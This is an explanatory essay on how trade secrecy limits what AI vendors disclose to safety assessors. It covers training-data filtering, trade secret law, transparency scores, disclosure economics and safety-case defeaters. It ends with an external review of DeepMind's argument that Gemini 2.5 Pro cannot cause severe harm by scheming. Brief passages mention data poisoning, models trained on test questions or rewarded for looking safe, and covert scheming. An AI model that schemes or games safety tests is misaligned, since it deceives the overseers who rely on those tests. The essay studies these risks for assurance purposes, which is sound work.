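# Trade secrets and what AI vendors disclose in safety assurance studies

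## What safety assurance is and what a trade secret is

Safety assurance means gathering evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use and presenting it so that someone other than the maker can check it. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, and governments and companies now do it for artificial intelligence. The vendor, the company that develops an AI model or component, holds most of the information about how it made the product. An assessor is a person or body outside the vendor that examines its safety claims. Assessors often need information that the vendor treats as a trade secret, meaning information that has commercial value because competitors do not have it.

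The filtering of training data illustrates the difficulty. A large language model learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Before training, the vendor removes some of that text, such as duplicates, advertisements, personal details and perhaps instructions for making weapons. If an assessor asks how the vendor did this and the vendor answers that the method is confidential, the assessor knows that a filter exists but nothing about what it removes.

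Published answers tend to be softer than that but about as informative. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models score AI companies on openness. For their *OpenAI Transparency Report*, they looked for the methods OpenAI used to process the training data of o3 and o4-mini, two models it released in 2025. They found one relevant sentence in OpenAI's safety documentation, about "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks", and gave it no points. Their sample of a good answer lists six steps, including removing duplicates and removing text that overlaps with the tests for the finished model. They also looked for how each method worked in practice, and gave no points for what they found, a mention of OpenAI's moderation tool and of "safety classifiers", programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable.

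An assessor has reason to press for details, because the fact that a vendor filtered its training data is only weak evidence that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. If dangerous material never enters the training data, the model may never acquire that knowledge. But the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons development, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. It adds that with datasets this large, it is hard to be sure that everything dangerous has been removed.

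A vendor also has reasons to keep details of its training data secret. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, filed in January 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI argued that developers spend heavily on finding good training data, particularly from sources their competitors are not using, and that rivals could use details of that data to copy or improve on its models.

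*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the conflict in set notation. P_M is the information the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the information the evaluator requires. There is a privacy problem when P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅, meaning at least one item is on both lists. The filtering method is such an item. The reverse problem (P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅) can arise when, for instance, an evaluator wants to hide its test questions from a vendor that asks to see them. The vendor's total number of secrets matters little compared with the overlap, which shrinks if the evaluator can manage with less information or the vendor reveals more.

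### A small safety case

Assessors and vendors often organise their evidence as a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. A safety case has three kinds of part. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes a fact. The argument is the rule that lets a reader infer the claim from the evidence, and it is easy to leave out because it can seem too obvious to state.

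A vendor might claim that its model gives a person without specialist training no real help in making a chemical weapon. The argument could be that a model can't give such help if it was not trained on the relevant material and does badly on questions about it. The evidence would include a record of what the vendor's filter removed from the training data and how much dangerous text a spot check found it had missed. It would also include the model's score on a set of weapons questions.

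Anthropic has published evidence of roughly this kind. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text from which a classifier had removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 percent, relative to a baseline of random guessing, and the models kept their useful abilities. An assessor who put those results into the small safety case above would probably return the claim to the vendor. Filtering made the model less dangerous, but a fall of a third leaves too much harmful capability to show that the model offers no real help. The vendor would have to weaken the claim or find more evidence.

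If the vendor withholds the filtering record, the assessor has only a test score and a promise. A low score might mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the questions failed to reveal it, and the record would have helped the assessor tell which. Such records matter more for AI than they would for a bridge. Lee and colleagues point out that classical safety cases were developed for systems that engineers built to a precise specification, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do after they have trained it. Without such a specification to check the model against, an assessor relies more on the history of how the vendor made it.

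The vendor often commissions the study by inviting outsiders to test a model before release. Governments commission others. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers share details of their tests with national AI safety institutes. A company or ministry that builds a product on someone else's model may need its own study. Lee and colleagues work through one for a government system that evaluates tenders. In their account, developers use a safety case to show that they designed and tested with the risks in mind, regulators use it to verify compliance before approving a system, and audit bodies use it to hold the owner to account from one version to the next. The public mostly sees a model report or system card, in which a vendor summarises its own safety testing.

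### The legal test for a trade secret

*18 U.S.C. §1839* (2021) defines a trade secret in US federal law. Almost any business or technical information can qualify, such as a formula, a plan or a piece of code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have actual or potential economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot easily discover it by proper means.

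The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets much the same conditions: the information is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026) explains that protection varied a good deal between member states until the directive gave them their first common definition. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that the wording follows TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on the subject.

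Secrecy here means secrecy from people in the trade. Congress made this clearer in 2016, when it replaced "the public" in the American definition with "another person who can obtain economic value" from the information. The European test refers to the circles that normally deal with that kind of information. A filtering technique that every AI engineer knows is therefore not a trade secret, even if the general public has never heard of it. But the way a vendor combines well-known steps can be a secret. The European definition covers the "precise configuration and assembly" of components, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, treats combinations similarly in its model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*.

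No office examines or registers trade secrets, so vendors initially decide for themselves what counts as one. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, observes that firms often get confirmation that something is a trade secret only in court, and that until then they have an incentive to treat as secret anything that might qualify. AI vendors apply the label to much more than algorithms.

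The xAI filing led to one of the few tests so far. The company asked a judge to suspend a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that information about its datasets was a trade secret. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 5 March 2026. JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI's Trade Secret Defense* reports that he accepted that training datasets could potentially qualify. But he was unimpressed by what he called "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The ruling was preliminary, and xAI may still prove its claim. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit heard the company's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision ten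 days later. Under Bernal's reasoning, a vendor has to point to particular information and show why it is secret and valuable.

### One filtering recipe under six protections

Trade secrecy is only one of the grounds on which a vendor can decline to answer, and people confuse it with the others. Suppose a vendor's recipe for filtering web pages consists of a list of websites to skip, a classifier that scores each remaining page for danger, a cut-off score above which it drops the page, and a script that runs these steps in a certain order.

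The list, the cut-off and the order probably qualify as trade secrets if the vendor has kept them behind access controls and competitors would gain from them. The general fact that the vendor filters its data almost certainly does not qualify. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, gives nearly the same example, in which a company with a novel filtering method could say that it curates and filters its datasets without putting the method at risk. Specific instructions are easier to claim as trade secrets than summaries are, because a competitor can use instructions to replicate a result.

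A patent, by contrast, requires the inventor to publish how the invention works. In return, the inventor can stop others from using it for a limited period, including those who thought of it independently. The holder of a trade secret publishes nothing but gets a weaker right. In both the United States and the European Union, a rival may lawfully arrive at the same recipe independently or by taking a product apart, although in Europe a contract can forbid taking it apart. Trade secret protection also ends once the recipe is public. The vendor could try to patent the filtering method, but it would have to give up secrecy over whatever it put in the application. Outsiders can learn little about a filter from the finished model, so secrecy is the natural choice. Attorneys in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* also cite the relative lack of other intellectual property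 protection for AI as one reason companies now go to court over trade secrets.

Copyright covers the script as a piece of writing but not the idea of dropping pages above a certain score, so a rival can write a new script for the same steps without infringing. An assessor who wants to know how the filter works, but not to copy its code, can mostly ignore copyright.

A non-disclosure agreement can cover anything the parties write into it, including information that is not legally a trade secret, but unlike trade secret law, it binds only those who sign. Such agreements also support trade secret protection. They are among the measures by which a company shows that it treats information as secret, and under the European directive, someone who breaches one by disclosing a trade secret acts unlawfully. A vendor can therefore show its recipe to an assessor who has signed an agreement without losing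 the trade secret. The vendor may legally refuse to show it, but the law seldom requires a refusal.

Personal data law protects the people whom the data describe. The recipe contains little or no personal data, but the pages it sorts may contain names and addresses. If they do, the vendor owes duties to the people concerned, whatever the dataset's commercial value. The European directive does not affect a person's right to see and correct the data a company holds about them.

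The remaining ground for withholding information is that publishing it would help someone do harm, which is called an information hazard. When Stanford CRFM compiled its *Google Transparency Report*, Google declined to name the sources of its training data, saying that granular detail could help attackers poison the data, which means planting text that makes a model misbehave. There is some basis for this worry, as Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents were enough to produce unwanted behaviour. In the recipe, the cut-off score and the list of skipped sites might help an attacker slip text past the filter, but a sentence saying that the vendor removes weapons material would help nobody. An assessor can respond to a trade secret claim by promising not to compete with the vendor or tell its competitors, whereas a vendor that claims a hazard will want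 to know how good the assessor's computer security is. Google gave no ground for withholding the size of its dataset, and an assessor who meets a refusal like that should ask for one.

### Four audiences for the same fact

For disclosure, who is asking matters as much as what they ask. The assessor wants enough detail to test a step in the safety case. A regulator wants to know whether the vendor complies with the law, and a business customer wants to know whether the model will behave inside its own product. The public includes people with a stake in the answer, but also every competitor.

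The European Union has written down some of these differences. Vendors of general-purpose models who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) commit to keeping a file on each model. The Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each item as intended for the AI Office (the Commission's supervisor for AI), national authorities or "downstream providers", the businesses that build on the model. Several items concern the filtering recipe.

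| Item in the file | AI Office | National authorities | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of how the vendor cleaned and filtered the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the vendor obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Methods for detecting unsuitable sources, such as illegal content | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for key design choices in training | Yes | Yes | No |
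| Number of data points | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |

Customers receive their items without having to ask. The authorities receive theirs only after the AI Office makes a request that states its legal basis and purpose, and they must keep them confidential. Even for the authorities, the recommended length for the methods of detecting unsuitable sources is only 400 words. A vendor can describe a filter in that space, but hardly in enough detail for anyone to test it, though the AI Office can ask for more. The code only encourages signatories to consider whether they could publish any of this information. Vendors must separately publish a summary of their training content, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary is meant to increase transparency and help parties such as copyright holders, whose questions differ from a safety assessor's.

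The form has no column for an outside assessor. What an assessor learns about the filter depends largely on what the vendor will agree to, and the vendor can agree to a lot while telling the public very little. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that outside testers have worked under non-disclosure agreements before a model's release and needed the company's approval to publish. OpenAI keeps the final say over what its system cards include. An assessor can also get an answer without seeing the underlying material. In one trial, an evaluator wanted to know whether a training dataset contained certain biological agents. A search flagged roughly 60 of more than 200,000 documents. EleutherAI, the research group that held the data, inspected the flagged documents and then passed on a summary.

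When a vendor says that its filtering method is confidential, it has made up to four decisions, and a good reason for one may be a poor reason for another. The risk of copying is a strong reason to keep the method from the public. It is a weaker reason to keep it from an assessor who has signed an agreement and sells no models, and weaker still for a regulator. The decisions also affect one another. The European directive leaves in force the rules under which public bodies may, or sometimes must, release information that companies have given them, so a vendor deciding what to tell a regulator has to consider that the public may see it too. A business customer may also be buying from a competitor, so what the vendor tells the customer could reach that competitor.

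## What AI vendors keep secret and why

A filtering recipe is a small part of what a vendor knows about its model. Before a release, the vendor's staff choose data, run trial versions, abandon most of them and settle on compromises, and outsiders can learn little of this from the finished product. According to Hattingh, potential AI trade secrets include architecture, training data, computing power, research ideas and "knowledge of what does not work". Even the fact that a developer is working on a particular capability could qualify.

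### The inventory

A model's architecture is the plan of its internal structure. Its weights are the numbers, sometimes trillions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds. Compute is the amount of calculation used in training. For each kind of information, the table gives a safety question it would help answer and what a rival would gain from it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies for openness, and the last column shows how many of them published the information.

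| Information | A safety question it helps answer | What a rival would gain | Companies publishing it (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Does the model have parts, such as a separate memory, that ordinary tests would miss? | A design it can reuse without paying for the research | 5 in detail |
| Weights | Can a user strip out the safeguards with a little further training? | The product itself | 5 |
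| Training data | Did the model learn from dangerous material, or from the test questions? | Good sources and ways of cleaning them | 5 gave the size |
| Compute | Is the model so much bigger than the last one that old test results no longer apply? | An idea of the vendor's costs and of what a similar model would take | 2 for the final training run |
| Training methods | Did training reward the model for looking safe to its testers? | Better performance from the same data and computers | About half named the stages; 1 released the code |
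| Failed experiments | Which safeguards did the vendor try without success? | Dead ends it can avoid | No indicator |
| Internal test results | How often did the model do something dangerous? | The model's weak points | 12 on capabilities, 4 on risks |
| Design trade-offs | How much capability did the vendor give up for safety, or the reverse? | The vendor's priorities and plans | No indicator |

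A company that publishes its model's weights gives away the product, and anyone can study or modify it. But the weights reveal little about how the model was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable releases with downloadable weights, none of which came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires. A public consortium has less to fear from competitors than a company does, and Mozilla's chief technology officer describes a Swiss one that released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

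The amount of compute used to train a model can affect how the law treats it. As Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability*, EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, published the compute for their final training runs. Wan and colleagues observe that developers are most secretive about the models that used the most compute, according to outside estimates.

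Assessors need to know about failed experiments because a vendor that tests many useless safeguards will probably see at least one pass by luck. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of passing. If a vendor tries twenty and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the vendor reports only that one, an assessor who doesn't know about the other nineteen has no reason to suspect that it isn't a genuine success.

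Rivals would also like to know about failed experiments, because they could then avoid paying to repeat them. IBM's figures give some idea of the savings. The company put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for finding good training settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for later training and related experiments. The search for settings therefore cost as much as the final pretraining run. Granite is a small model, and failed experiments presumably cost larger vendors more.

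Test results are the only information in the table that vendors advertise, but they seldom publish enough for anyone to check them. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. Only IBM did so for tests of risk. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that figure, an assessor can't tell whether a high score on a chemistry test reflects understanding or memory, and could judge a model safer than it is because it was trained on the safety test's questions.

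### How much vendors publish

The 13 companies averaged about 41 points out of 100 in the latest index, which covers their flagship models as of May 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney had the lowest scores, at 14 each.

The average had been 58 in 2024, and according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* (2025), Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. These falls probably overstate the change, since Wan and colleagues rewrote the questions between the two editions. They kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, added 55 and made several of the others stricter. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute in 2024 and withheld it in 2025, though it was still among the three most open companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports a drop in participation,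 which does not depend on scoring. Only 30 percent of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, compared with 74 percent a year earlier.

Companies say much more about how people may use a model than about how they made it. On average they earned 9.2 of 34 points for data, compute and other ingredients, and 17.8 of 36 for distribution, use and monitoring. The best-covered topics included acceptable use policies, which a company has to show its customers anyway. Vendors also publish plans more readily than records. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks in 2025, more than double the number a year before. These frameworks describe the tests and safeguards a developer intends to apply as its models become more capable. An assessor can use a framework to learn what a vendor promised to do, but still needs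 internal records to find out whether the vendor did it.

Scores vary widely around the averages. IBM earned every point for disclosing how it built its model, while Midjourney and the French company Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that individual companies' choices explain much of the difference, because the market neither forces a company to disclose nor prevents it from disclosing nearly everything. That seems right about the market, but IBM's position is unusual, and the reasons other vendors give for secrecy still need to be examined.

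### A trade-off disclosed by its result

Design trade-offs are hard to find in public documents, partly because a vendor that describes one admits that its product could have been safer or more useful. Bengio and colleagues give coding as an example. Customers value a model that writes good software, but the same skill helps attackers break into computers.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI faced this choice with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training, and promises to release the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot increased the additional training. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises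 in its reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect with an internal test that used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the removals.

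The removals lowered the model's score by 9.5 points to 81 percent, which doubled the share of tasks it failed from 9.5 to 19 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3 percent, so the removals undid only about a sixth of the gain since then. In its defence, Moonshot says it did not want to extend what freely available models can do, and by its own count a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same test.

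Moonshot published this result without disclosing its method. Maier found no information on changes to the architecture, the training data or the compute. A competitor learns something useful, that removing security material has a limited effect on hacking, but doesn't learn how to build a better coding model. An assessor learns that the vendor made a trade-off and roughly what it achieved. It is unclear whether 9.5 points is the most that removal can achieve or whether the removal was incomplete. An assessor would also want the same comparison for ordinary coding, to see how much coding ability the vendor gave up, and a test of whether someone with the weights could train the lost skill back in.

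Outsiders also cannot easily check the comparison, because Moonshot used its own test. They can use the weights to examine the released model, but the 90.5 percent result comes from a version that Moonshot could not publish without defeating the purpose of the exercise. Even so, Maier calls it a rare with-and-without comparison and suggests that people could ask other developers for the same. That request would be reasonable, since disclosing a pair of scores would harm a vendor much less than disclosing a recipe.

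### The commercial case for secrecy

Vendors argue that disclosure would let rivals copy their work or progress faster even without copying, and that companies would then invest less in new models. Each claim is true of some information in the inventory, but vendors tend to apply them to all of it.

Copying is the most serious worry for weights and code, because a rival can use them as they are. It is also a plausible worry for training data, as xAI argued in its California case. But much of what an assessor wants would not help a rival copy a model. Nobody can build a model from the rate at which another model gave dangerous answers, or from the percentage of test questions that appeared in its training data. IBM's example also counts against the broadest version of the claim, since the company was almost completely open, even naming its licensed data sources, and went on selling its models.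 A leading laboratory might not be able to do the same, though. If its lead depends on a few unpublished methods, it has more to lose than IBM, which makes small models and sells them partly on trust.

A rival can also save time without copying anything, by learning which methods work at large scale and which have failed. The vendor then loses some of its advantage, but whether the public also loses depends on what the rival learns. If one company discovers that a popular safeguard doesn't work and keeps the finding secret, others may go on relying on it. Vendors have a better argument for keeping secret the methods that make models more capable. Kierans and colleagues themselves say that competition pushes companies to race ahead at the expense of thorough safety work, and faster rivals could make that worse. But that argument doesn't extend to the results of safety tests, which vendors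 can usually publish without revealing those methods.

The claim about investment follows from the other two. A company will hesitate to spend billions on research if competitors can share the benefits for free, which is a common justification for trade secret law. Kierans and colleagues reply with the example of aviation. The DO-178C standard requires makers of aircraft software to document their work throughout the software's life, and regulators in the United States and Europe can audit the records. Kierans and colleagues think this has helped innovation because companies are less uncertain about who is liable for what. They also cite research on nuclear power by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and concluded that thorough documentation of governance can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance and finance easier to get.

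The aviation example is good evidence for a narrower conclusion than Kierans and colleagues draw. Aircraft suppliers show their records to a regulator but not to competitors. This suggests that AI vendors could open their files to assessors without frightening off investors, but it is little evidence of what would happen if they published everything. Kierans and colleagues also don't measure investment in AI companies, where investors may be paying largely for a technical lead.

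#### The charge of overclaiming

Critics also object to the trade secret label itself, because the legal test is so broad that a vendor can apply the label to almost anything it would prefer not to discuss. Hattingh describes AI as one of several industries that made increasingly broad secrecy claims under pressure to publish. Fracking companies claimed secrecy for the chemicals they used, cigarette makers for their ingredients, and listed companies for their staff diversity figures. Owners of sentencing algorithms used in American courts also claimed secrecy.

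A vendor may also keep secrets for reasons unrelated to competition. Wan and colleagues think that copyright suits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that disclosing risks could expose companies to claims from customers who are harmed. A company that fears either can cite trade secrecy instead. Companies also cite security, but selectively. Anthropic and Google both cited it when they declined to answer some of the index's questions, yet both disclosed how they protect their weights from theft, which one might expect to be the most sensitive subject.

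A list of data sources can be both valuable to a competitor and awkward in court, so a trade secret claim can be true even when the vendor has other reasons for secrecy. Hattingh accepts that AI companies have extremely valuable secrets and strong reasons to protect them. But an assessor should give the label alone little weight. It is more useful to ask the vendor which competitors could use the information, and how. A vendor with a real secret can normally answer in general terms without revealing it, for example by saying that a rival could buy the same licensed archive. A reply such as "our data practices are proprietary" only repeats the claim.

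### What silence shows

If a vendor declines to answer, a sceptical reader may assume that the answer is bad. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers when this assumption is justified. Suppose a model's safety is scored from 0 to 100. The vendor knows the score, while buyers know only that every score is equally likely. The vendor can prove its score at no cost or say nothing, and it wants buyers to rate the model as highly as possible.

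If every vendor stays silent, buyers assume the average, which is 50. Every vendor above 50 then does better by disclosing. Once they do, buyers know that a silent vendor is between 0 and 50, and they assume 25. Vendors above 25 now do better by disclosing too. The assumed figure halves at every step, until only a vendor at 0 has nothing to gain from disclosing. On this theory, buyers who assume the worst about silent vendors can get full disclosure without legal intervention.

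Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 how the process stops if disclosure has a cost, for instance because competitors learn from it. Call the cost c and measure it on the same scale. A vendor at some figure t will be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. If it discloses, it ends up with t − c. If it stays silent, it ends up with t/2, because buyers assume it is average among the silent vendors, who lie between 0 and t. The two are equal when t = 2c.

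If disclosure costs 20, every vendor below 40 stays silent and buyers value each of them at 20. A vendor at 35 would be left with only 15 after disclosing, so it prefers to let buyers underrate it. Silence still lowers buyers' estimate of a vendor, because every vendor above 40 discloses, but buyers can't tell a vendor at 35 from one at 2. If the cost exceeds 50, no vendor discloses and buyers learn nothing from silence.

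An assessor who wants to interpret a refusal should therefore ask how an answer would have harmed the vendor. Twelve companies published capability results, but only four published risk results at release. Competition can't easily explain the gap, because a rival would probably learn at least as much from a detailed account of what a model can do. Good capability scores help to sell a product, whereas Wan and colleagues suggest that risk results invite lawsuits. The cost in Verrecchia's example is fixed, but a lawsuit is likely to cost more when the results are worse, so silence about risk tests is a worse sign than the simple calculation implies.

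The better a vendor's training method, the more a rival would gain from learning it, so the vendors that keep their methods secret may include some of the best. Silence about training data is even harder to interpret, because a company facing a copyright suit has reason not to disclose its sources whether or not they contain anything dangerous.

The theory also assumes that the vendor knows the answer, can prove it and will be rewarded for disclosing it. None of this is certain in AI. No company disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests, and some may never have measured it. Moonshot's hacking scores come from a test that outsiders can't run, so even an honest vendor may struggle to convince a sceptic. As for rewards, the four companies in the index that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that serve both businesses and the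 public. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask harder questions because they take on some of the model's risk. This fits the theory, since these customers can buy from another vendor if they get no answer. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored 39.

The largest American laboratories rank in the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. If so, the public puts some pressure on them, but not enough to start the chain of disclosures that Grossman and Milgrom described.

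Lowering the cost of disclosure would have more effect, and a confidentiality agreement with an assessor is one way to do this. If the cost in the example fell from 20 to 5, only vendors below 10 would still prefer to say nothing, and an assessor could then treat silence as a serious warning.

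## How missing information weakens a safety case

An assessor can learn something about a vendor from what it withholds, but without the missing fact may be unable to tell whether a step in the safety case has failed. Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a doubt that would break a step in the argument if it proved true. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose maker claims that it can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up.

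Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, write the reasoning in a safety case like this:

if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …

E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are defeaters. The dots are there because nobody can list every exception. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim directly. An undermining defeater shows that the evidence is wrong. An undercutting defeater is a reason the claim could be false even if the evidence is right.

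A vendor might cite a low score on weapons questions to show that its model is no real help in making a chemical weapon. If a tester has already obtained useful instructions from the model, that rebuts the claim. Errors in marking the answers would undermine the score. If the testers asked each question only once, the score may be accurate but show little about what a determined user could get, which undercuts the inference from the score to the claim. An assessor who has only the score can't settle any of these doubts, though the vendor's internal test records would probably settle them all.

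Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain how to handle doubts about a safety case under Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking such cases. If an investigation refutes the doubt, the case stands. If it confirms the doubt, the vendor must either change the case, and perhaps the system too, or openly accept the flaw as a residual risk, which is allowed only if the risk is small. Until someone investigates, the doubted step counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on it, up to the top-level claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, add that the step also stays unsupported if an investigation can neither refute nor confirm the doubt. Assessors often can't do either when a vendor withholds a fact.

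A vendor's claim that its model doesn't help people make weapons may be true even if it is unsupported. But the vendor is making the claim, so it is responsible for supporting it. This rule is strict, and an assessor who applied it to every missing detail would never finish. The assessor can accept some doubts as residual risks, but someone then has to judge how likely the problem is and how much harm it would do, and they may need the withheld fact to make that judgement.

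Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence by how many of the known doubts someone has eliminated. Secrecy distorts this measure because it prevents assessors from discovering doubts. An assessor who doesn't know that the vendor changed its filter halfway through training won't ask what the old filter let in. A vendor that discloses little may therefore face fewer doubts than one that discloses a lot, and look better as a result.

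A single weak step can also greatly reduce confidence in a claim. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95 percent confident in the fragment's claim, they needed to be 99.3 percent confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. If a missing document lowered confidence in just one component to 80 percent, confidence in the claim would fall to about 77 percent. Even certainty about the other six would raise it only to 80 percent. The calculation assumes that the components are independent. Confidence would fall less if the vendor had a separate argument to support the weak step.

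### Absent, summarised or out of context

Evidence may be missing from a safety case because the vendor never produced it or because the vendor is keeping it secret, and outsiders often can't tell which. A vendor that never measured how much dangerous text its filter missed still has to measure it, while one that is withholding the figure has to decide whether to release it. An assessor should start by asking whether the evidence exists, a question the vendor can usually answer without giving away a secret.

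Sometimes the assessor receives only a summary. A vendor might report that outside chemists found its model no more useful than a search engine. The assessor then knows the conclusion, but not how many chemists took part, whether they disagreed or what they counted as useful. The vendor's staff made choices when they wrote the summary, and the assessor has to trust those choices without seeing them.

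The vendor may also share complete results but withhold their context. The assessor might have every question, every answer and the final score, without knowing which version of the model the testers used, how hard they tried, or whether the version on sale can search the web. This gap is easy to overlook because the results themselves are complete. Gohar and colleagues recommend recording the version, the operating conditions and the affected component with each defeater, because an answer that was right for last month's model, or for a model without web access, may be wrong for the current one.

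#### What context is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much hidden context can matter. Suppose that 20 percent of models of a certain kind are dangerous. A safe model passes the safety test 95 percent of the time. A dangerous model passes 10 percent of the time if the testers did their job well, and 60 percent of the time if they did it badly. A particular model has passed. If q is the chance that a dangerous model passes, the chance that this one is dangerous is:

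0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8 × 0.95)

The table gives the same calculation for 1,000 imaginary models, of which 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe.

| What the assessor believes about the testing | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was good | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| Good and bad are equally likely | 70 | 760 | 8.4% |
| It was bad | 120 | 760 | 13.6% |

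An assessor who knows that the testing was good puts the risk at 2.6 percent, while one who doesn't know whether it was puts the risk at 8.4 percent for the same model and the same result. The test was still worth running, since the risk was 20 percent beforehand. But if the assessor's limit is 5 percent, the model is acceptable only to someone who is at least 80 percent sure that the testing was good. The vendor could provide much of that assurance by describing how long the testers worked and what methods they used to draw out hidden abilities.

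Even odds may be too generous to a vendor that refuses to describe its testing, since silence can itself be a warning sign.

Real assessors rarely know any of these numbers. Nobody has a large stock of models known to be dangerous to try a test on, so the 10 and 60 percent would be guesses. The calculation can help assessors decide which questions to ask, but it shouldn't decide whether a model is safe. The outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case tried to weigh its evidence in a similar way, but they left point estimates out of their main findings because the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

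### The review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest available account of what happens when outsiders examine an AI safety case without the documents behind it. It examines the argument, published by DeepMind researchers in 2025, that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Because this is an inability argument, DeepMind did not have to prove that the model's goals were good.

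DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and where it is running. It also argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, citing the model's results on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped develop. DeepMind clarified its headline claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on what the company had published, which did not include several documents they would expect to accompany a safety case.

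| What was missing | What the reviewers could not tell | What they did about it |
|---|---|---|
| A system model, which describes the parts of the system and how they interact | Whether the claim covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards | Built their own model, with 11 components |
| Deployment details | Who would use the model, for what and under whose oversight | Considered use within DeepMind and across Google |
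| A structured hazard analysis | How likely and how serious each danger was, and whether the list was complete | Worked out their own routes to severe harm |
| A definition of severe harm | How much harm the claim ruled out | Set a threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties |

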